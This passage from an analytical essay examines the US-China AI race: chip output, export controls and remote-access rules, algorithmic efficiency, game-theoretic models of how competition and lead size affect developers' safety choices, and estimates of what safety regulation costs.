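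Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on the contest with China, cites similar figures, with Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These match the high case in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. McGuire called this case "very aggressive" and said its 2025 figure was double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI has since put actual 2025 output at 800,000, so the high case was right for that year. Epoch's 2026 estimate lies halfway between McGuire's middle and high cases. Even with this higher output, Huawei still makes only a small percentage of what Nvidia does, because Nvidia is growing so fast.

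Software also holds Chinese chips back. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. This problem may shrink with time, because developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have good reason to find and report faults in Huawei's software, and each repair makes the next project easier. According to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026), Chinese designers now supply more than half of their home market. That is a real change, but the market is short of chips, so a large share of it can still be a small amount of computing power.

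### Chips from abroad

Chinese developers also use foreign chips, and how many they can get depends on decisions in Washington that can change within months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how chips got past the early controls. The wording of the controls allowed Nvidia to sell slightly altered versions of its chips, on which DeepSeek built its early success. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made processors for Huawei that gave China as much computing power as about one million H100s. Nvidia has since cited Huawei's stockpile as an argument against the controls. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher who spoke to The Wire China, drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that Huawei would not have gone to TSMC if it could make so many chips itself.

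In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the best chip that could previously be sold there legally. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. IFP had estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026, but less than four times as much if the government approved the B30A, a still newer chip. The administration declined to allow the B30A, but the estimate shows that one licensing decision can change the ratio more in a year than Chinese factories could in several.

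Renting chips was easier still, because American law controlled their sale but not their use from a distance. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. In November the Commerce Department's export control agency issued a regulation, which it said was meant to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026).

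Since 19 November, the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) has required a licence from anyone who exports or passes on advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 counts for about 16,000, so roughly 750 of them reach the limit. Data centres that work as one count together. Those that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them.

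A few hundred chips are far too few to train a leading model, so the rule would end most of this renting if the government enforced it strictly and granted few licences, though neither is certain yet. The rule applies to sellers who know how the buyer will use the chips, and it does not change smuggling or licensed sales of the H200.

### The falling cost of a given capability

Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach each level of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that the efficiency of training methods improves about sixfold a year. Epoch AI puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and speculatively guesses that OpenAI's o1, which came out about four months earlier, used ten times as much.

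At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could repeat the leader's current best training run after about 15 months, provided it had access to the better methods. If its compute also grew fourfold a year, roughly the pace at which the largest training runs have grown since 2018, it would need about nine months. With the same growth, a developer starting with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about a year and a half. These are best cases for the follower, because new methods take time to spread.

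The leader's compute and methods improve along with its rivals', so a rival with a constant fraction of the leader's compute stays a constant time behind. More developers can reach any fixed level of capability as the years pass, but reaching the frontier gets easier only when the frontier slows down, either because the next step has proved hard or because the leading companies have agreed to wait. Costs keep falling in either case, so companies that could never have kept up with a moving leader reach the level where it stopped. A long timeline of this kind therefore adds rivals even if no single rival gets better at research.

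### The case for a lasting American lead

Parrack, who writes for Forethought, thinks the United States has room to run its frontier research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI, because its main advantage is computing power. Parrack estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, which implies the same diminishing returns to compute that Gan assumes.

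An American company could then keep up by using as much compute for research as its Chinese rival, and put the rest into safety and security. If it used twice as much for research, its lead would grow. Even if the two countries' research were level, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China put half of its one unit of compute into research and the United States matched that amount, China would have 0.5 units left for deployment and the United States 8.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack adds that haste also causes delays, and that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

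One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies split a ninefold advantage equally, each would have 2.25 times China's total, enough to do research 1.5 times as fast. In practice each would have less, because other firms own much of the American compute.

Another worry is that export controls might fail while the United States slows down. This one is more serious because, at IFP's ratio of less than four to one, the same four companies would each have less compute than a pooled Chinese project.

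Parrack also asks what would happen if China pulled ahead by accident. In Gan's model, a follower that passes the leader has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the former leader's full speed. The old leader could soon regain the lead, unless the new one did something irreversible in the meantime.

How much lead does a given compute ratio support? Gan's constant-speed rule for where the gap settles gives an answer if research speed rises with the square root of compute and the two sides use their chips equally well. With diffusion at 13.3% of the gap a month, as in the twelve-month case, the results are:

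| American compute relative to Chinese | Where the ratio comes from | Lead (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 to 1 | IFP, 2026 with no exports or smuggling | 6.2 | 12.9 |
| 9 to 1 | Parrack | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 4 to 1 | just above IFP's estimate with B30A sales | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 2 to 1 | hypothetical | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 to 1 | parity | 0 | 0 |

If the compute ratio falls from 31 to 9, the leader's lead shrinks by little more than a month, but the catch-up time shrinks by more than four months. Large changes in the ratio, or large errors in estimating it, therefore barely show up in the measured lag. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the lag in capability has stayed much the same because the compute gap has.

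The equations also limit how far an advantage in chips can extend a lead. However little research a follower does, its lag cannot exceed 1/δ, which is 7.5 months when diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap a month. Anthropic's essay argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped smuggling, remote access and distillation. At a compute ratio of nine to one, diffusion would have to fall by more than half for a 12-month lead and by about four fifths for a 24-month lead. Limits on chips would therefore not be enough, and Anthropic does ask for limits on diffusion as well. It also competes with the Chinese companies whose access it wants to restrict, so it has an interest in the policies its forecast supports.

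Anthropic also argues that compute produces better methods as well as bigger models, because researchers need it to run experiments, and that this advantage will grow as AI does more of the research. CNAS, a Washington think tank, made a similar argument in July 2025 and expected the capability gap between the two countries to widen if trends held. Measurements since then conflict on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The effect may still be too weak to see, since AI has only recently begun to do a large share of research.

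### Algorithms and compute

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. Seven months earlier, the company's essay on China said that most gains had come from using more compute. Both claims can be true, since the essay covered more than a decade and Kaplan covered recent years, but they suggest different policies.

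The newer statement weakens the idea that a lack of chips alone holds rivals back. A run of 10^26 operations takes about three months on 30,000 H100s if each manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is about 3% of what Huawei will make this year, although DeepSeek has found Huawei's chips hard to use for training. If methods matter more than the size of the final run, a stolen or leaked method is more useful to a rival, and security protects a lead more than another limit on chips would.

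Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to Epoch AI, most of what AI companies spend on computing goes to experiments, and the modern language model, the scaling laws and reasoning models all came from companies with a lot of compute. A chip shortage would therefore slow a follower's own discoveries much more than its ability to repeat someone else's. This fits the record since 2023, in which Chinese developers have matched one American advance after another within months but have not yet led the field in general ability.

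### Three years and twenty years

Most of this evidence favours the leader over the next two or three years. China will remain short of advanced memory and without the best lithography machines for at least that long, and Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecast that the decisive period would fall in 2027 and 2028, while SMIC was still catching up. If AI takes over most research in that time, the side with more chips can run more AI researchers. A theft, or a decision to sell China better chips, could still overturn the advantage within months.

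Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic's essay assumes transformative AI will arrive in 2028 and reach armies within weeks. His research found that electricity and other general-purpose technologies took decades to change economies and armed forces. If AI's effects on national power take ten years or more, the benefits of export controls shrink and their drawbacks grow, because the controls push China to build an independent chip industry and supply chains that later controls cannot affect. A reader replied that the critique hardly considers AI that improves itself. Recent forecasts of expert-level AI also make rapid effects harder to dismiss, but his argument about chips depends only on how many years pass.

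Anthropic answers that China was already investing heavily in chips before the controls existed and that its industry still shows little sign of challenging the American lead. Production figures so far support this, but they are much weaker evidence about the 2030s. Epoch AI's projections end around 2030, about when Chinese memory production may have grown tenfold and Huawei plans to start stacking processors vertically to compensate for its coarser manufacturing. Chinese lithography machines may follow. Nobody has a comparable projection for 2035 or 2045, and Forethought's odds of American leadership in those years are judgments.

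By the equations above, if the compute ratio fell from nine to one to four to one over those years, the leader's lead would shrink by little more than a month, but its catch-up time would fall from eight months to about five. Most of the loss would come from the follower's growing ability to do without the leader.

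## What formal models say about close races and many racers

The argument for haste assumes that a leader takes less care when its margin shrinks. Researchers can't test this experimentally on real companies, so they use game theory, which works out what players do when each pursues its own interest and expects the others to do the same. In many of the models, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In most of the models, more racers mean more danger, but results differ on whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one.

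### A race with a single prize

Many later papers build on a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

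A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's abilities, and the best is ahead of the second best by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by going just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

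s = Δ / e,

so this is the most safety the leader can afford before the second team finds it worthwhile to overtake. (If the gap is larger than *e*, the leader can choose total safety.) With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the gap halves, safety falls to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. In this model, then, a smaller margin does mean less safety, in direct proportion.

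The gap between the best two of *n* random abilities averages μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams join. As long as μ is no larger than *e*, the overall chance of disaster is

1 − μ / (e(n + 1)).

A longer version covers larger values of μ. Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the case in which no team knows anyone's ability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, μ/(en), or total safety if that number exceeds 1. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

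| Teams | Enmity 1, abilities known | Enmity 1, abilities unknown | Enmity 0.5, abilities known | Enmity 0.5, abilities unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 42% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 67% | 53% | 33% |
| 5 | 83% | 80% | 67% | 60% |

Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 are about as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1. The percentages are high because, at μ = 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up for any difference in ability. The risk falls when ability counts for more.

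Extra teams do not always add risk. If each team knows its own ability but not the others', only weak teams gamble, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Sharing the prize works like lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by all firms that the winner will give part of any enormous profit to good causes. Suppose they pledge half, and a firm regards the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity is then multiplied by 0.625, which lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5 in the earlier example, and the leader's safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.8 with no change in its lead.

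Real developers watch each other for years, change course and sometimes overtake one another, rather than choosing their precautions once and waiting for the result. Later models allow for this, and in them the simple relation between gap and safety does not always hold.

### When the laggard can catch up

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states over many periods. Each state's knowledge of a technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level, so a laggard can catch up or pull ahead. In each period a state may also deploy either the most powerful version its knowledge allows or a weaker one it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Deployment is safe once a state reaches level 3. A disaster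 lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1, so both states would rather lose than share a disaster.

Consider two states tied at level 2. If both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of winning safely, so each expects to lose e/2. Suppose that one of them deploys the weaker version now. The attempt ends the race with probability *p*, which spares the state that expected loss, and causes a disaster with probability δ. Deploying early pays if p × e/2 is greater than δ, that is, if

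e × p > 2δ.

With a disaster risk of 1% and a 12.5% chance that an attempt ends the race, a state stops waiting once enmity exceeds 0.16.

The same product of enmity and performance decides whether a gap or a tie is more dangerous:

- If it is below 2δ, nobody deploys before the technology is safe.
- In a middle range, a laggard waits, because it could only deploy a version at the limit of its knowledge, and that is too risky. Once it catches up, both states deploy the weaker version. The tie is riskier than the gap.
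- If the product is higher still, a laggard gambles at once on technology that it barely understands. Should it catch up, it can get the same performance from a version that it understands better. Here the gap is riskier than the tie.

Stafford and his co-authors prove this pattern for certain ranges of the disaster risks and the speed of progress, and they found something similar numerically over a wide range of other values. Racers far behind give up, and those level with the leader don't need to cut corners. The danger comes from a racer slightly behind, who has a chance of winning only by cutting corners. Higher enmity never lowers the risk at any position.

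The result extends to three states. One leader with two laggards is safest when enmity or the laggards' performance is low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. So in this model, having more states near the front can raise or lower risk, depending on enmity and the laggards' performance.

Extra years of safety research could make a disaster more likely if the research stops partway. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, states avoid deploying the most powerful versions of their AI when each such deployment carries a disaster risk of more than about 20%, but deploy them at every stage of the race when the risk is below about 17%. Research that cuts the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements lower the overall risk.

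The model assumes that either state can win in any period, however far behind it is. In a race that ends when the trailing state gives up, Stafford and colleagues expect the most corner-cutting around the time it stops being close. That pattern would fit the simpler model better.

### Short races and long ones

Neither model includes a timeline. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) makes the length of the race a parameter, *W*, the number of development rounds a team needs to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. In each round a team plays safe or unsafe. Safe play has a small cost and moves at speed 1, while unsafe play is free and moves at a higher speed *s*. Each round also brings market income, which the teams share in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a large prize *B*. With probability *p*, a team that plays unsafe throughout suffers a setback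 and loses everything it has earned. Regulators may also catch it in any round, and it then earns nothing for that round.

These teams are not perfect reasoners. They copy whichever strategy has been earning more, and Han and his co-authors compute which strategy spreads.

In a short race the prize outweighs everything else. With W = 100 and B = 10,000, it is worth 100 a round, against market income of 4. Two safe teams share the prize and earn B/2W a round. Two unsafe teams finish *s* times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so they earn (1 − p)sB/2W. Safety is better for the pair when

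p > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, and this makes unsafe play attractive to copy. Safe play spreads only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all teams end up unsafe, although all would earn more if everyone were safe.

In a long race, income from each round decides the outcome, because the same prize spread over a million rounds is worth only 0.01 a round. If unsafe teams have an even chance of being caught in each round, the model's payoffs favour safe play whatever the setback risk, even below 33%, where the teams would earn more by being reckless. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may sometimes have to encourage risk-taking in long races. They base this on a measure of welfare that counts the racers' earnings but not harm to anyone else.

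This is the only one of these models in which a longer race by itself makes players more careful, which goes against the argument for haste. The effect depends on the prize staying the same while the number of rounds grows. Total income from the rounds equals the prize of 10,000 after 2,500 rounds, but it would take 250,000 rounds to equal a prize of a million. So a 20-year race can still be "short" in this sense if expert-level AI is worth far more than all the products that companies sell on the way to it.

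Adding teams to a short race widens the range of conditions in which every team neglects safety, even though all would be better off being careful. It also eliminates the conditions in which caution spreads without intervention. One unsafe team is enough to win the race. The result is weaker when companies compete unevenly. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same race on networks where a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few, and unsafe play became much rarer.

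People may not behave as any of these equations suggest. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested human players and language models on a version of this race with a hidden number of rounds. Unsafe play earned more in every round but added to the risk of losing the prize at the end. The language models settled on more extreme policies than the people did.

### Racing past the safety threshold and waiting

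*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) has the most detailed treatment of a leader that slows down. Its model has no finish line or final prize. Two firms choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives at a rate called the hazard, which can rise with the distance above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up.

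Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. In pacing, a firm that is behind races until it draws level. The leader runs to whatever distance beyond the safety threshold suits it best, which may be zero, and waits there until the threshold or the rival catches up. Once the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, both advance at the threshold's speed. If the threshold is too far behind, the leader never stops, because it would lose too much growth by waiting.

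Which pattern can last depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | Which patterns are equilibria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing only | even if both firms held back, each would lose more in growth than it gained in safety |
| Between the two limits | racing and pacing | each firm does best by doing what its rival does |
| Above (1 − g)α | pacing, and no longer racing | slowing down pays even against a rival that never slows |

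The hazard may change during a race, so the paper compares these limits with an average, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety moves at half speed, so the limits are 0.5 and 1.

In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In that example, with a hazard of 0.9, both firms would earn more if both paced. But if the follower will race regardless, a leader that slows until the follower draws level and then resumes gets a payoff of 0.3396, against 0.3448 for racing at once. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep the leader racing. Faster safety progress lowers both limits, which makes pacing easier to sustain. More patient firms also pace more readily when the hazard grows with distance.

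A lead plays a different role here than in the argument for haste. The leader gives up its lead because it expects the follower to pace once the two are level. When the follower catches up, the leader stops waiting and the period of joint restraint begins.

The result changes if firms can hide what they have. In an extension, a rival learns of a new model only when the firm deploys it, after a lag *L*. A firm that breaks the pace can then race unseen for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g). Below the lower limit nothing sustains pacing, and at or above the upper limit pacing survives any lag. In between, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the example's numbers and a hazard that is constant above the threshold, the longest tolerable lag comes out as follows:

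| Hazard | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

The model's unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. Nobody can convert that into months, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. When the danger is only slightly above the lower limit, almost any secrecy destroys restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal models. Such lags do occur, since Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its restricted launch.

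*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper from July, supports the same conclusion for firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. In its model, if firms see each other's progress very poorly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. With good enough monitoring, every equilibrium ends in a stop, although each firm would prefer to stop second. Two rational firms are also less likely to race forever the more confident each is that its rival is rational.

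This contradicts the 2013 model, in which knowing the others' abilities raises the risk. Each team in that model moves once, so it can use this information only to decide how much safety to give up. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use it to reward restraint and respond to a breach. AI companies and governments interact repeatedly, so the newer result is the better guide for them.

### What makes companies hurry

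In a November paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much of AI companies' hurry comes from competition. Three equally advanced companies go through the same takeoff as in Gan's model of a pause, and each chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. A month of delay usually lowers the total hazard because it gives safety knowledge time to build up. Gan calculates the smallest reduction in hazard that would make a company accept the delay, and calls it the hurdle.

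For three companies the hurdle is about 8.25% a month, and it has three parts:

- Discounting contributes 0.25%, because a company prefers its profits sooner.
- Shared hazard contributes 0.50%. Each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it wants three times as much reduction in return for the same delay.
- The contest contributes 7.5%, because arriving a month earlier improves a company's chance of the commercial prize.

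In symbols the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly an early arrival improves the odds and π the prize's share of the industry's value. A single rule that set the same research share for everyone would face a hurdle of only *r*. The consequences are large:

| Who decides | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
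|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing companies | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing companies | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Competition and shared hazard both contribute to the race. Without competition, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. If the companies still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33%. Averaged over the two orders in which these factors can be removed, competition accounts for about 65% of the difference between racing and a common rule. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

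These numbers describe a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project and sets κ so that three companies choose to devote half of their compute to capability research. The size of the contest effect depends largely on that value of κ. The steep rise in risk with the number of companies depends on the same settings, though Gan shows that the hurdle rises with every company added if industry hazard at a common research share is held fixed.

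One careful company achieves little on its own. If it alone adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Requiring more safety work also helps less than it seems, because companies race harder in response. Raising the share of compute that every company must spend on safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance to 54%. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, because it asks for safety audits but does not limit speed.

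Gan's model assumes the companies are level, but its formula for winning the prize also applies when one is ahead. With two level companies, arriving a month earlier improves a company's odds by an amount equivalent to about 2.25% of its payoff. The figure is 1.9% for a company six months ahead and 1.5% for one a year ahead. With three companies, a year's lead over two level rivals lowers it from 2.5% to 2.1%. A leader is under less pressure, but the difference is modest at the lags of two to ten months that benchmarks have shown. Losing such a lead would change the leader's incentives less than gaining another serious competitor.

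Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result about the number of racers from different assumptions. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

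### Where the models disagree about closeness

| Model | A smaller gap | More racers |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | more risk if abilities are known | usually more risk |
| Stafford and colleagues | more risk at moderate enmity, less if enmity is high and the laggard is capable | depends on the same conditions |
| Han and colleagues | teams start level | more unsafe play in short races |
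| Fudenberg and Koh | can begin joint pacing | two firms only |
| Gan | slightly more pressure | more pressure on each company |

The models differ in who can cause the disaster. In the 2013 model, the most able team always wins and a laggard never deploys anything, so only the winner's precautions matter, and a close rival forces it to drop them. In the model by Stafford and his co-authors, a laggard can deploy too, and a desperate one with immature technology can be more dangerous than a hurried leader.

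In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a player's chance of winning depends on its lead and on whether it races while the other pauses. If racing multiplies a player's odds by *e*, about 2.7, then racing against a paused rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73% in a tie. Racing adds only 7 percentage points for a leader that starts at 88%, but it raises the laggard's chance from 12% to 27%. A close race therefore makes racing more tempting for both players, and when there is a gap, the laggard has more to gain from it.

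The models also differ on whether a greater danger makes players stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard rules out racing because a leader can lower the danger by pausing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If a disaster hurts both players equally, whoever causes it, a player that fears its rival will deploy anyway faces the same loss whether it goes first or second, so even an enormous loss may not deter it. The results differ because they depend on whether one player's restraint reduces the danger. It does when the leader is the main source of risk, but much less when a rival a few months behind would soon build the same thing.

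Extreme closeness may be safer still. In Gan's model, if every company immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead and they would stop racing. Each company's research would advance everyone's frontier, so the company would bear the full danger it added, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the same publications, and real companies publish late and incompletely.

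Theory therefore gives more support to the claim that additional competitors make a race more dangerous than to the claim that smaller leads do. In most of these models, longer timelines should increase the pressure to cut corners if they add serious competitors. If they only bring one existing rival closer, that pressure can rise or fall. China's developers have trailed by several months, which makes them a capable laggard in Stafford's sense if either side could still win. If a six-month lead were enough to decide the race, they would count as out of it.

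### Whether the race has a finish line

All these results weaken if coming first is worth little. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, that this is true of the race between the United States and China. Unlike the space race, which ended with a landing on the Moon, they see military AI as a continuing accumulation of capabilities. A temporary lead becomes permanent, they say, only if the leader uses it to conquer or disable its competitor, and anyone who wants to win in that sense should say so openly.

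Arbel and Tokson add that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up also helps its rivals advance. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. They accept that leads in advanced lithography and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, but these depend on factories and manufacturing skill that rivals can't download. In commerce, they argue, AI products have few of the network effects that lock customers in, and users switch to whatever is cheaper or more convenient.

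If they are right, the prize in the models should be small. In the 2013 model, a small prize means lower enmity, which lets the leader be safer with the same gap. In Han's model, it means a long race, in which safe play spreads. In Gan's model, it corresponds to the case without the contest, where the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%.

A race does not need a finish line, however. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and so no final sprint, but its firms still race forever when the hazard is low, because a more capable firm earns more each day and takes income from its rival.

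Governments' beliefs also matter, even when they are false. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who believes this behaves like a player with high enmity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they saw falling behind a rival as unacceptable. Arbel and Tokson agree that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, since each country's investment looks like a threat to the other.

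Their argument is weakest on AI that improves itself. They concede that such AI could make a lead last, but only if its growth is exponential, and they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. In their view, rivals would catch up once their own systems also began improving themselves. But if AI speeds up AI research as much as Gan assumes, then late in the takeoff a rival only three months behind would be far behind the leader in ability.

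Arbel and Tokson also accept that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could bring enormous strategic advantages, but they argue that building it before anyone can control it would be reckless. That is a reason not to race, but it does not show that the advantages would be small. A leader would still need time to turn its lead into an advantage that a rival could not undo. If the rival can catch up before then, it loses little by coming second, and the leader has much less reason to hurry.

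## Whether leaders spend a lead on safety, and how much safety costs

The argument for haste treats a lead as time that a careful developer can spend on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*, that every month of lead would matter for safety because developers in a tight race would abandon caution. But a smaller lead makes the world less safe only if the leader would have used the larger one for safety, and if the necessary safety work takes longer than the smaller lead allows.

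### The price of safety rules

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of safety in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He started from the bills legislators were then discussing, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Such rules require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, tell the government about any that could, and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

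Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already do this kind of testing, have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the work itself, about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more that he expected GPT-6 to cost to train. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% instead. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1%. If the United States has ten times China's compute, a 2% burden would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times.

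His figure for training costs now looks high. A run of 10^26 operations, the upper limit Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, would cost roughly $130 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H100. Testing at $25 million would be almost a fifth of that. But companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so their whole research budget is a better comparison than one training run, and testing is still a small share of that budget.

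In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's points but not the conclusion. The estimate works only if a company can keep safety staff apart from everyone else, and Krishnan doubts that any organisation can. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, and he thinks it slows the business by far more than that. He also expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

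Krishnan gives no figure for the lost speed, and the comparison with Facebook is an analogy. Gan's constant-speed rule can show how much a loss of speed would matter. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier table of compute ratios.

| Burden on a leader with ten times its follower's compute | Lead (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| Costs 2% higher (Alexander's estimate) | 5.1 | 8.6 |
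| Costs doubled (ten rules at 10% each) | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| Research 10% slower | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| Research 30% slower | 4.1 | 6.0 |

Alexander's 2% shortens the time a rival needs to catch up with the leader by about two days. A 10% loss of research speed shortens it by more than three weeks, so Krishnan is right that friction could matter much more than the direct expense. But selling China enough chips to bring the compute ratio down to two to one would shorten it by about six months. Alexander makes the same comparison and points out that some opponents of safety rules support those sales.

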